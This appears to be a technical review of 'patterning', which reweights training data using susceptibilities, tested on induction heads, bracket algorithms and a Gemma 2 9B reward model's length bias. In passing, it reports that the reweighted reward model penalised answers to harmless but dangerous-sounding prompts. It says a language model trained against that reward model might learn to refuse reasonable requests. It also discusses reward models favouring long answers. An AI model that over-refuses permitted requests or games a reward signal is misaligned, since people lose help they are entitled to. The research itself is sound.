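Weak modes are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated strengths. If both strengths in the example were estimated 0.1 too low, the calculated data changes would be 0.256 and 2.5. The strong mode would move by 1.03 units, close to the target, but the weak one would move by 1.25. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ, where σ is the strength, with σ/(σ² + r), where r is a small positive number. This prevents enormous data changes when a strength is close to zero. With r = 0.25, the data changes in the example become about 0.25 and 1, so the weak mode moves only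 half as far as intended.

PC2, the component that separates the induction circuit from the other heads, is a fairly weak mode. In Wang and Murfet's analysis of the original model, PC1 accounts for 95.75% of the variance and PC2 for 2.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of a mode's strength, so PC1 is about 6.5 times as strong. Changing the balance between the induction circuit and the other heads should therefore take a data change about 6.5 times as large as the one needed to move all the heads together by the same distance.

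### Reweighting tokens by their PC2 scores

Wang and Murfet targeted a change along PC2 alone. With a single mode, the pseudo-inverse reduces to one division, and the solution is to reweight tokens in proportion to their PC2 scores. The experiment therefore tests whether PC2 is a useful direction, but not whether the pseudo-inverse can combine several modes correctly.

The procedure had four steps:

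1. Measure the susceptibilities of all 16 heads in the original trained model, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps.
2. Calculate each token's PC2 score. Induction patterns have strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, the most negative tokens belonged to rare technical terms, starting from their second appearance.
3. Give every token with a score below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with scores above 0 keep a weight of 1, and the weights in between follow a straight line. A token with a score of −1 gets a weight of 0.5 in the first condition and 2.5 in the last.
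4. Train four new models from scratch in each condition, multiplying each token's loss by its weight. Training lasted up to about 20,000 steps, or roughly five passes over the same text.

This departs from the formula, which would also change the weights of tokens with positive scores, such as word endings.

The team detected induction heads using the prefix-matching score, which is a head's average attention to the tokens that an induction head would copy in a repeated random sequence. The PC2 figures in the table come from one model per condition.

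| Weight of strong induction tokens | Induction heads | PC2's share of variance | Loss on the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% | Highest |
| 1 (baseline) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% | Lowest |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than baseline | 2.88% | In between |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% | In between |

The prefix-matching scores are the best evidence that the intervention worked, because they come directly from the attention patterns and don't depend on SGLD. The scores of previous-token heads changed similarly, so the intervention affected both halves of the circuit.

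PC2's share of the variance fell to a third of its baseline value when the team suppressed the circuit, but it did not rise when they strengthened the circuit. With a weight of 4, it was below the baseline. PC2's share can show that the circuit is missing, but it is not a good measure of the circuit's strength.

Speeding up the induction circuit also did not make the model better overall. All three altered weightings (0, 2 and 4) gave a higher loss on the original text than the baseline did. For weights of 0 and 2, the loss curves separated from the baseline at about the time the circuit normally forms. For a weight of 4, the curve separated earlier, perhaps because the circuit formed earlier or the weighting was more extreme.

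The team checked for side effects by averaging the susceptibilities over each category of token. With a weight of 0, the averages for induction patterns shrank by about a factor of ten, but those for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. Some of the change in other categories is expected, because PC2 contrasts induction patterns with word endings and does not isolate induction. With weights of 2 and 4, the final averages in most categories stayed close to the baseline.

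### Removing and creating groups of tokens

In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand to check that a change in the data leads to a recognisable change in the susceptibilities.

The researchers first tried to remove the spacing fin, the group of spacing tokens that stands out on the UMAP maps. They replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces leading into line breaks with a single line break. In the retrained model, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near one end of the map and were much less coherently ordered by run length. The retrained model had slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text, but nearly the same loss on text without long runs of spaces. The damage was therefore mostly limited to the removed pattern.

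They then tried to create a similar fin for closing curly brackets. They gave each one in the training text a 50% chance of being replaced by a run of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. The new model's map had a second fin, in which brackets were arranged by how many others came before them. The model's loss on the original text was almost unchanged.

The removal is more convincing than the bracket fin, because the team measured both models on the same original text. For the fin, they measured the new model on the edited text, which contains long runs of brackets that are rare in the original. They do not show a map of the original model on the edited text, so it is hard to tell how much of the fin comes from what the new model learned and how much comes from adding long runs to the tokens on the map.

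### Would filtering repeated text work as well?

In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet compared their reweighted training only with training at normal weights. They report no run that gave the same weights to tokens chosen at random or by a simple rule. Choosing tokens at random would show how much of the effect comes from ignoring or multiplying that many tokens, regardless of which ones. A simple rule would be an even more useful comparison, because anyone who knows what induction heads do could guess that repeated text encourages them.

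#### Suppressing induction with a simple rule

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons for suppression in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using models with 1 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the two-layer model has. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens that already appeared in the same context. For example, if "Zorin Vale" appears twice, the second "Vale" doesn't count toward the loss. Hapax excluded 31.7% of the tokens this way.

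At step 5,000, the team tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The normal model was right 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. Over the full training run, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with one head in the Hapax model.

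The suppression was incomplete. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on this task was 66% below the normal model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. One possible reason is that the rule misses near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it. A broader rule that also covered similar tokens removed 52.5% of the tokens and left accuracy 89% below the normal model's.

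Hapax also raised the validation loss to 3.76 at step 5,000, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 with random tokens removed. This fits Wang and Murfet's result that models without the induction circuit had the highest loss. But the Hapax model could still learn tasks from examples in its prompt when the prompt did not contain the answer. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

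#### Speeding it up with repetitive text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* used influence functions to score training samples by their effect on a single head, in four small Pythia models. The researchers then retrained the models over the period in which induction heads form. Duplicating the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form sooner, and deleting those samples delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating or deleting random samples made almost no difference.

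The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings that repeated a few letters. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores of all four model sizes by about 10% to 16% by the end of the period. The samples were selected using influence scores from the smallest model, so developers may not need to recompute the scores for each larger model.

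In this study, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated samples. Wang and Murfet's larger effect is consistent with this, since they changed the weights throughout training and their strongest suppression removed the clearest induction tokens. Deleting a tenth of the samples still leaves much repeated text.

The random controls in these two studies make it unlikely that Wang and Murfet's effects come only from changing how many tokens count, though neither study tested random tokens with a weight of 4.

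*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* varied the amount of repetition directly, training two-layer models on selections of natural text in which different proportions of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, induction scores rose more steeply and ended higher. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The amount of repetition had no statistically significant effect on when the scores began to rise, although they tended to rise earlier with more repetition and there were few settings to compare. Some of the speed-up in the other studies may therefore be faster growth from a similar starting time.

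#### What susceptibilities could add

Susceptibilities might select tokens more precisely than a rule such as Hapax does. Hapax ignores every repeated pair, including common ones such as "of the", which a model can predict without induction. PC2 scores give more weight to tokens on which the induction circuit responds differently from the other heads. Researchers could test whether this matters by reweighting the same number of tokens with each method and comparing the effects on induction heads and on the rest of the model. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

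They could also help with mechanisms that nobody knows a rule for. Wang and Murfet argue that a single pattern can be spread over many different examples, so a handwritten filter may miss much of it or damage other patterns. This is the best argument for the method, but the induction circuit is a poor test of it because researchers already understood the circuit and the text that encourages it. The fin experiments don't test it either, since the team designed both edits by hand.

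### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment is closer to the case where nobody knows a rule in advance. They trained small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. A model can do this with either of two algorithms:

- **Nested** accepts a sequence only if every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match and none is left open.
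- **Equal-Count** accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

The two algorithms disagree only on sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The training data contains none of these, so both algorithms classify all of it correctly. The team used these sequences as the out-of-distribution test. The correct answer is always to reject them, so a model using Nested scores close to 1 and a model using Equal-Count scores close to 0. The 100 models trained on the original data scored 0.310 on average, and most had learned Equal-Count.

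When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. The team therefore looked for training examples that would raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's. They measured the susceptibilities of whole models to 1,024 training sequences and compared the three models that scored highest on the test with the three that scored lowest.

The pseudo-inverse gives an exact weight for every sequence, but the team used an approximation, the difference between the two susceptibilities. They then studied the sequences with the largest differences, described them in words, and generated about 19,000 new ones of each kind:

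- **Almost nested** sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The team expected them to raise the LLC of Nested and so favour Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal** sequences have two more brackets of one type than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead in the count for at least half of the sequence. The team expected them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count and so favour Nested.

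The researchers replaced some of the original incorrect sequences with several copies of the new ones and trained 100 models on each modified dataset. With almost nested sequences, average test accuracy fell to 0.004 and every model learned Equal-Count. With almost equal sequences, average test accuracy rose to 0.497. Both changes were in the intended direction, and the researchers had found the examples using only data that the two algorithms classify identically.

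The LLC measurements matched the explanation in only one case. As predicted, almost nested sequences raised the LLC of Nested models and barely changed that of Equal-Count models. Almost equal sequences were expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count models, but the LLC fell in all the models. Because it fell most in Nested models, the LLC difference between the two kinds of model still shifted in favour of Nested, so the intervention worked, though not as planned.

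The effect of the almost equal sequences may also have a simpler explanation. A model that counts brackets has to notice a difference of only two, while a model that checks nesting can often reject the sequence as soon as a closing bracket comes too early, so a person might have guessed that these examples would encourage Nested. As in the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet do not compare their examples with ones chosen by hand or with other new sequences chosen at random. The effect of the almost nested sequences was larger and is harder to guess in advance.

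### From a small shift to a full training run

Susceptibilities describe how a trained model responds to small changes in the data, but Wang and Murfet used them to make large changes and then trained new models from scratch.

#### The size of the change

Elliott and Murfet write the weight of an example as 1 + ε · s, where s comes from the pseudo-inverse and ε sets the size of the intervention. If s is −3, the weight is 0.7 when ε is 0.1, but −0.5 when ε is 0.5, and a negative weight would train the model to make that example less likely. The theory holds only for small ε, so in practice researchers take the direction of the change from the theory and choose its size by trial and error.

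Setting a weight to 0 or 4 is a large change. Wang and Murfet suggest that this may be why the LLC moved unexpectedly in the bracket task. In the induction experiment, they compare only the direction of the effect with the prediction, not its size. Testing a series of smaller changes would show where the prediction starts to fail.

#### The posterior and gradient descent

Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, so that they can apply predictions about the local posterior to real training. They describe this assumption as a hypothesis with some support and count their own results as further evidence for it.

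The induction result is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Gradient descent learns more from tokens with a larger weight, so extra weight on repeated text should encourage induction heads even if the posterior plays no role. The bracket result is somewhat better evidence, because both algorithms already fit every example. But new examples also change the gradients early in training, before a model has settled on either algorithm.

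A more direct test would be to continue training from a checkpoint with and without a small change in the data, then compare the result with the susceptibilities. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) used a similar design but briefly tripled the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) instead of changing the data. Truong trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and repeated each continuation three times. After 500 steps, the response differed much more between checkpoints than between repetitions, with a reliability of 0.93. Responses to real training can therefore be consistent enough to measure, at least in a very small model.

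#### When the data arrives

Wang and Murfet based each token's weight on susceptibilities from the finished model and kept it fixed throughout training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of an example can change during training and even reverse.

They first used a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network separates animals from plants before it separates mammals from birds. At first, training on "dog" helps it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, training on "dog" interferes with learning about "sparrow", because the network has to learn how the two differ. They confirmed this by retraining the network without particular examples.

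They then trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and gave induction tokens four times their usual weight during a single 500-step window. They identified these tokens with a simple rule. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the windows starting at steps 0 and 1,000 delayed the heads or disrupted their formation. It made little difference at first in the window starting at step 2,000. In later windows, it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

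Bayesian influence functions, measured on the unmodified run, matched this pattern. Extra weight helped while the influence of induction tokens on one another was quickly becoming more favourable. This suggests using a rule that takes little compute to select the tokens, and a measurement from singular learning theory to decide when to reweight them. But all the runs shared the same starting weights and data order, so it is unclear how much the best window would vary if these changed.

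The induction heads in Wang and Murfet's experiment formed earlier even though the extra weight began at step 0. Any early harm was apparently smaller than the later benefit, although the two studies also selected their tokens differently. A fixed weighting may therefore be less efficient than a well-timed one. Wang and Murfet plan to develop a version that adjusts the data as training goes on.

### What patterning costs

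Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes and count a backward pass as three. Training the original model took about 15 million, and computing the susceptibilities for one map took about 40 million. The induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as training the original model.

Most of this compute goes to giving every training token its own score. The text for 4,000 steps contains 400,000 sequences. For each of the 16 heads, the team ran four chains of 300 draws, which makes 19,200 forward passes per sequence and 7.68 billion in total. They scored only enough text for 8% of the original training run, and scoring all of it would have taken more than 6,000 times as much compute as training. Hapax, by contrast, only checks which pairs of tokens have already appeared.

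Wang and Murfet expect measurement to require less compute relative to training as models grow. If training data grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens and components grows only linearly. If researchers instead score a fixed share of the training text, the ratio of measurement compute to training compute stays the same, and it rises if they also measure more heads.

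The team suggests training a second model that uses less compute to predict the susceptibilities of new text, and intervening only during short critical periods. Reducing compute in these ways would matter a great deal for larger models, such as the 9-billion-parameter model to which researchers later applied patterning.

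## Has the method steered training in a model with billions of parameters?

Researchers have used patterning to change the benchmark scores of a model with 9 billion parameters, but they have not shown that it changed a chosen mechanism inside the model. The evidence comes from one study, *Patterning in Practice*, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet published in September 2026. They reweighted the training data of a reward model (a language model that scores other models' answers) to reduce its bias towards long answers. All three work at Resolution, a non-profit founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute.

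### Reward models and long answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores responses to prompts, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the language model learns to write long answers.

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. If the model gives them scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss on the pair is

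−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here σ(r⁺ − r⁻) is the probability the model assigns to the chosen response being better. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

In open preference datasets, the chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models amplify this mild tendency. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that a set of superficial features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences.

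To measure such biases, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. They produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

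- **Easy:** the correct response has the richer style, so a bias towards length or formatting helps.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the richer style, so the bias hurts.

For example, one reward model gave 4.48 to a short, correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same statement with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong statement. The model therefore passes the comparison between the two short statements by 0.01 and fails the comparison with the longer one, which is the kind used in the Hard split.

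### From a benchmark to a weight for every pair

Wang, Donoway and Murfet started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google, and a public dataset of 74,508 preference pairs called Skywork. They used the following procedure:

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs with equal weight. It was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, worse than guessing.
2. Use an adaptive version of SGLD to sample weight settings around this model, in four chains of 100 draws.
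3. At each sampled setting, compute the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each RM-Bench split. From these losses, calculate each pair's susceptibility for each split, with the split's loss as the observable. With three splits, each pair has three susceptibilities.
4. Choose a target. The main one was +2 for the Easy loss, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. The pseudo-inverse turns this target into a score s for each pair, and the pair's weight is 1 + 250 · s.
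5. Train a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

Two parts of the Skywork data, OffsetBias and Magpie Ultra, show how the weights come about. OffsetBias is a collection of pairs that other researchers built to counteract style bias. On the benchmark's general-knowledge prompts, its pairs have average susceptibilities of +0.026 for Easy, −0.015 for Normal and −0.074 for Hard, so giving them more weight should move all three losses in the intended direction. Multiplying each value by the target for that split and adding the results gives 0.21 for OffsetBias, compared with −0.01 for Magpie Ultra. The pseudo-inverse, which also corrects for correlations between the splits, likewise gave OffsetBias pairs more weight on average than Magpie Ultra pairs. The susceptibilities therefore showed, without any labels, that OffsetBias pairs work against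 the bias.

The Magpie Ultra result is less reassuring. These pairs look sensible, and their susceptibilities suggest that they mostly reduce the loss on the benchmark. The method gives them less weight because they help more on Easy than on Hard, so it can discount useful data.

About 5% of the weights were negative. For these, the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value, so the new model learned to prefer the response the dataset marked as worse. This swap is not equivalent to a negative weight. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the swapped pair pushes the model's parameters about 7.4 times as hard as it should under the theory. The team calls the swap a heuristic and does not report a run with the negative weights set to zero.

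### What changed on the benchmark

The team also tried a finer target with fifteen observables. It separates the safety prompts that a model should refuse from those it should answer, which makes five categories, and uses one observable for each category's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. In every category, the aim is to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and keep the Normal loss unchanged.

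The first row shows the unmodified model's accuracy, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. All figures are averages over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three observables | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
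| Fifteen observables | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

The gains on Hard have a standard error of 1.2 points, so they are well above the variation between training runs. But all five runs used the same weights, so the standard error does not include errors in the susceptibilities.

With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal did not improve, although the target included a lower loss there. The new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content when both responses had the same style.

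The gain also varied widely between subjects. On general-knowledge prompts, accuracy on Hard rose by 36.0 points and ended almost equal to accuracy on Easy, as it should in an unbiased model. On code prompts, accuracy on Hard rose by only 0.3 points. Because the benchmark gives its four subjects equal weight, general knowledge contributed 9.0 points of the 14.2-point average gain, although it accounts for fewer than a tenth of the prompts.

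The fifteen-observable target is a better test of how precisely patterning can steer, because it specifies different changes for different categories. It specified the largest change for code, but accuracy on the Hard code comparisons rose by only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Mathematics gained 22.7 points, although its specified change was half as large. The method moved most categories in the intended direction, but the sizes of the changes had little relation to those specified.

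The intervention was too strong for the theory to predict these sizes. At a strength of 250, the first-order formula predicts changes in the losses about as large as the target, such as a fall of 2 in the Hard loss. These changes are comparable to the losses themselves, so the theory gives only the direction of the change. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe the usefulness of that direction at this strength as an empirical finding.

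### The benchmark also set the target

The team calculated the weights from losses on the same 1,327 prompts that they later used to measure the improvement. The new model never trained on those prompts, and three numbers per training pair can encode little about the answers to individual questions. But the weights could still fit peculiarities of this benchmark, such as how its incorrect answers were written. The team could have avoided this problem by calculating the weights from half the prompts and evaluating the model on the other half.

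RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent test either, because the team consulted its results when choosing the targets and the strength. They describe it as a validation set. The gains on RM-Bench came with a loss on RewardBench 2, and that loss was three times as large for the finer target.

A milder target in the same study gave a better trade-off. It raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8, while the RewardBench 2 score fell by 0.2 points, which is within the error. Developers would probably find this result more useful than the larger headline gain.

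None of these tests shows what happens when a language model trains against the new reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a length penalty shortened a language model's responses but also made the model overconfident, and its factual accuracy fell. It also describes a correction that removed the link between reward and length on test data, but the bias returned when the reward model picked the best of several responses. The Gemma study suggests setting targets based on the language model's own behaviour as a next step.

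### Would a simpler method do as well?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet compare their results with *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method that removes formatting bias without retraining. Sun and colleagues write responses with and without Markdown, find ten sparse autoencoder features that respond consistently to the difference, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points, and the largest gain was 10.3. When they chose the features using responses from RM-Bench itself, the gain on one model was 13.2 points.

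The Gemma study gives SteerRM's strongest result as 13.2 points, but Sun and colleagues also report larger gains. Applying features found in one reward model to two others raised their Hard accuracy by 14.2 and 28.4 points. Overall accuracy rose slightly in the first of these and fell by 6.5 points in the second. The two methods therefore achieve similar gains, but on different reward models, so the figures don't show which is better. SteerRM needs far less compute. Calculating the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on B200s, which are high-end GPUs. With susceptibilities, each new target also requires another training run.

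Both methods leave the preference data unchanged. Companies usually collect and curate more data instead, which can work much better. An 8-billion-parameter model from a project that curated 26 million pairs gets 86.5% of Hard comparisons right, compared with 56.6% for the patterned Gemma model.

#### Reweighting by length alone

The study includes one simple baseline, in which a pair's weight depends only on how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one. In a single run, this weighting raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41.3 points and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. The model now favoured short answers. In a comparable single run, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered RewardBench 2 by 1.5.

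This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the length rule was much more aggressive. It gave a weight of about −1.5 to a pair whose chosen response was one standard deviation longer than usual, while most of the patterning weights were between 0.4 and 1.5. The team acknowledges that a gentler length rule would have done less damage and might have matched patterning. They designed the baseline to check whether the length signal in their weights could explain the result, and did not tune it to perform well.

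Differences in word count explain only about 5% of the variation in the patterning weights with three observables, and almost none with fifteen, so the weights reflect more than length. But their correlations with formatting features such as headings and lists nearly disappear among pairs of similar length, so the three-observable target corrected mainly for length.

#### Missing comparisons

The study doesn't report a run that shuffled the same weights among the pairs, or one that only removed the most biased pairs. It also doesn't report a comparison with ordinary influence functions. That comparison would be particularly useful because the susceptibilities here are the same kind of quantity as a Bayesian influence function.

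Fine-tuning results suggest that such comparisons could matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, and often worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better, and better than rewriting those in random examples.

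Luo and colleagues changed only 2.5% of their examples, whereas the Gemma study changed the weight of almost every pair. This difference could explain why reweighting worked in the Gemma study. But that study also swapped the responses in about 5% of the pairs when it used three observables and 18% when it used fifteen. A swap changes what the model learns from an example, so it resembles rewriting, and some of the effect may have come from the swaps.

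### Tracing a side effect to the data

The three-observable target had its largest side effect on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, and the incorrect one refuses. On the Easy comparisons, where the correct response is also more detailed, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A language model trained with this reward model might learn to refuse reasonable requests.

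The team suspected that the weights had penalised training pairs of the same form, in which a long answer is preferred to a short refusal. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response had more than twice as many words. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset.

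Length explains a little over half of this reduction. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The rest of the reduction was specific to refusals.

To test the explanation, the team reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs, fewer than 3% of the total, to 1 and retrained the model five times. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for harmless prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, a reduction of about 70% in the damage. The gain on Hard across the whole benchmark was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the drop on RewardBench 2 did not change. The team did not try resetting other pairs with similar differences in length, so the result doesn't show how much the refusals themselves mattered.

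A practical advantage of reweighting is that every weight belongs to a training pair people can read, so they can look for likely side effects before retraining. In this case, though, the researchers examined the weights only after seeing the damage, and they knew what to look for because they knew the benchmark.

The fifteen-observable target also avoided most of the damage, losing only 1.7 points on the same comparisons. It lost 5.6 points on Easy across the whole benchmark, compared with 10.9 for the manual correction, but it also gained less on Hard and lost more on RewardBench 2.

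### Do the weights work on other models?

The team used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train reward models from three other language models, without calculating any new susceptibilities. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Easy, three observables | Hard, three observables | Hard, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | +8.3 |
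| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | +1.9 |

Within the Gemma family, the effects were about as large as in the original model. Developers could therefore calculate weights once and use them for a model three times the size. Calculating the weights on the 2-billion-parameter model would save more compute, but the team did not test whether those weights would work for the larger models.

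The evidence that the weights work at all for Llama is weak. The gains of 2.8 and 1.9 points have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.1, so they could plausibly be due to chance. SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points on another reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B.

The difference between the two families is hard to explain if the weights only remove a length cue from the data, because the unmodified Llama model was about as biased as the Gemma models. Perhaps the weights depend on how Gemma models represent the text. The training settings also differed, with a learning rate five times as high for Llama as for Gemma 2 9B. Running the length-only baseline on both families would help separate these explanations.

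### Losses on a benchmark or structure inside the model?

In the small language model, Wang and Murfet chose tokens by how individual heads responded to them, then checked the attention patterns of the retrained models. The Gemma study instead used losses on groups of benchmark questions as its observables and judged success by accuracy on those questions. Such a target doesn't specify which heads or circuits should change, and many different internal changes could produce the same scores.

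Steering by benchmark losses lets developers target any bias that a benchmark measures, even if nobody knows which mechanism causes it. It also requires only one set of samples for the whole model, instead of one for each head.

The stage of training matters too. The induction experiment changed the data from the start of training and affected whether a circuit formed. The reward model started from Gemma 2 9B, which had already finished its main training, and was trained for only one pass over the preference pairs, so it probably inherited its representations of length and formatting. Sun and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B still worked well in the first ten layers of reward models built from it, and that most formatting features were in the first few layers. Reward training may therefore mainly change how later layers use these features, and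 reweighting the pairs could reduce that use without removing or creating any mechanism.

#### The case for an effect on structure

Wang, Donoway and Murfet think bias lies in how the model computes its reward, for example in whether it uses length. They argue that this internal structure shapes the loss landscape around the trained model. Because an average over the local posterior depends on that landscape, they expect the average to reflect structure that the loss at the trained weights alone would not show.

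Other work by the same group gives this some support. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* that susceptibilities revealed changes inside a small grid-world agent that did not show in its learned behaviour. That agent was far simpler than Gemma, and the finding is about measuring structure, not steering it.

There is also reason to doubt the argument for this observable. In the earlier model with one weight and a quadratic loss, slopes did not affect a head's susceptibility, because the training loss is flat at its minimum. But training does not minimise the loss on RM-Bench, so that loss usually has a slope at the checkpoint. The slopes would then usually contribute most to the covariance, as they do in a Bayesian influence function.

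The susceptibilities in the Gemma study may therefore mostly show whether a small training step on a pair would raise or lower the benchmark loss. The sampler settings make this more likely, because the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below about 167. This could be enough to choose useful weights, but researchers could get similar information without sampling by comparing gradients, which the study does not do.

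Wang and Murfet had earlier said that patterning requires susceptibilities to be sensitive to internal structure and to change measurably when the data changes. The Gemma study reports the accuracy of its retrained models but not their susceptibilities, so it doesn't test either requirement at this scale.

Researchers could check this directly by finding the direction that represents length in the original and patterned reward models, then testing whether the patterned model's score depends less on it. This would be feasible because *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple linear probes on a reward model's internal vectors can detect and reduce length bias, though not more complex biases such as a preference for flattery. Researchers could also use the public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 to check whether the same features are still present.

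### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Gemma study or another application of patterning to a model with billions of parameters. The closest later work, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), tested whether susceptibilities can guide the choice of training data in a transformer with 15 million parameters.

The transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty cells in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. The researchers calculated susceptibilities from the loss on critical cells, which have to be filled for the path to exist, and concluded that the model would learn more about paths from sparser grids. They then retrained it on different mixtures of sparse and dense grids. It was faster at learning to produce connected paths when the mixture had a larger share of sparse grids,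 and slower when it had a larger share of dense ones.

The researchers confirmed this prediction about a capability by retraining, but they chose the new mixtures by hand instead of inverting a response matrix. The susceptibilities predicted the result more clearly than simpler measurements such as the loss and the size of its gradient. Of the simpler measurements, a comparison of gradients came closest, showing some of the same pattern.
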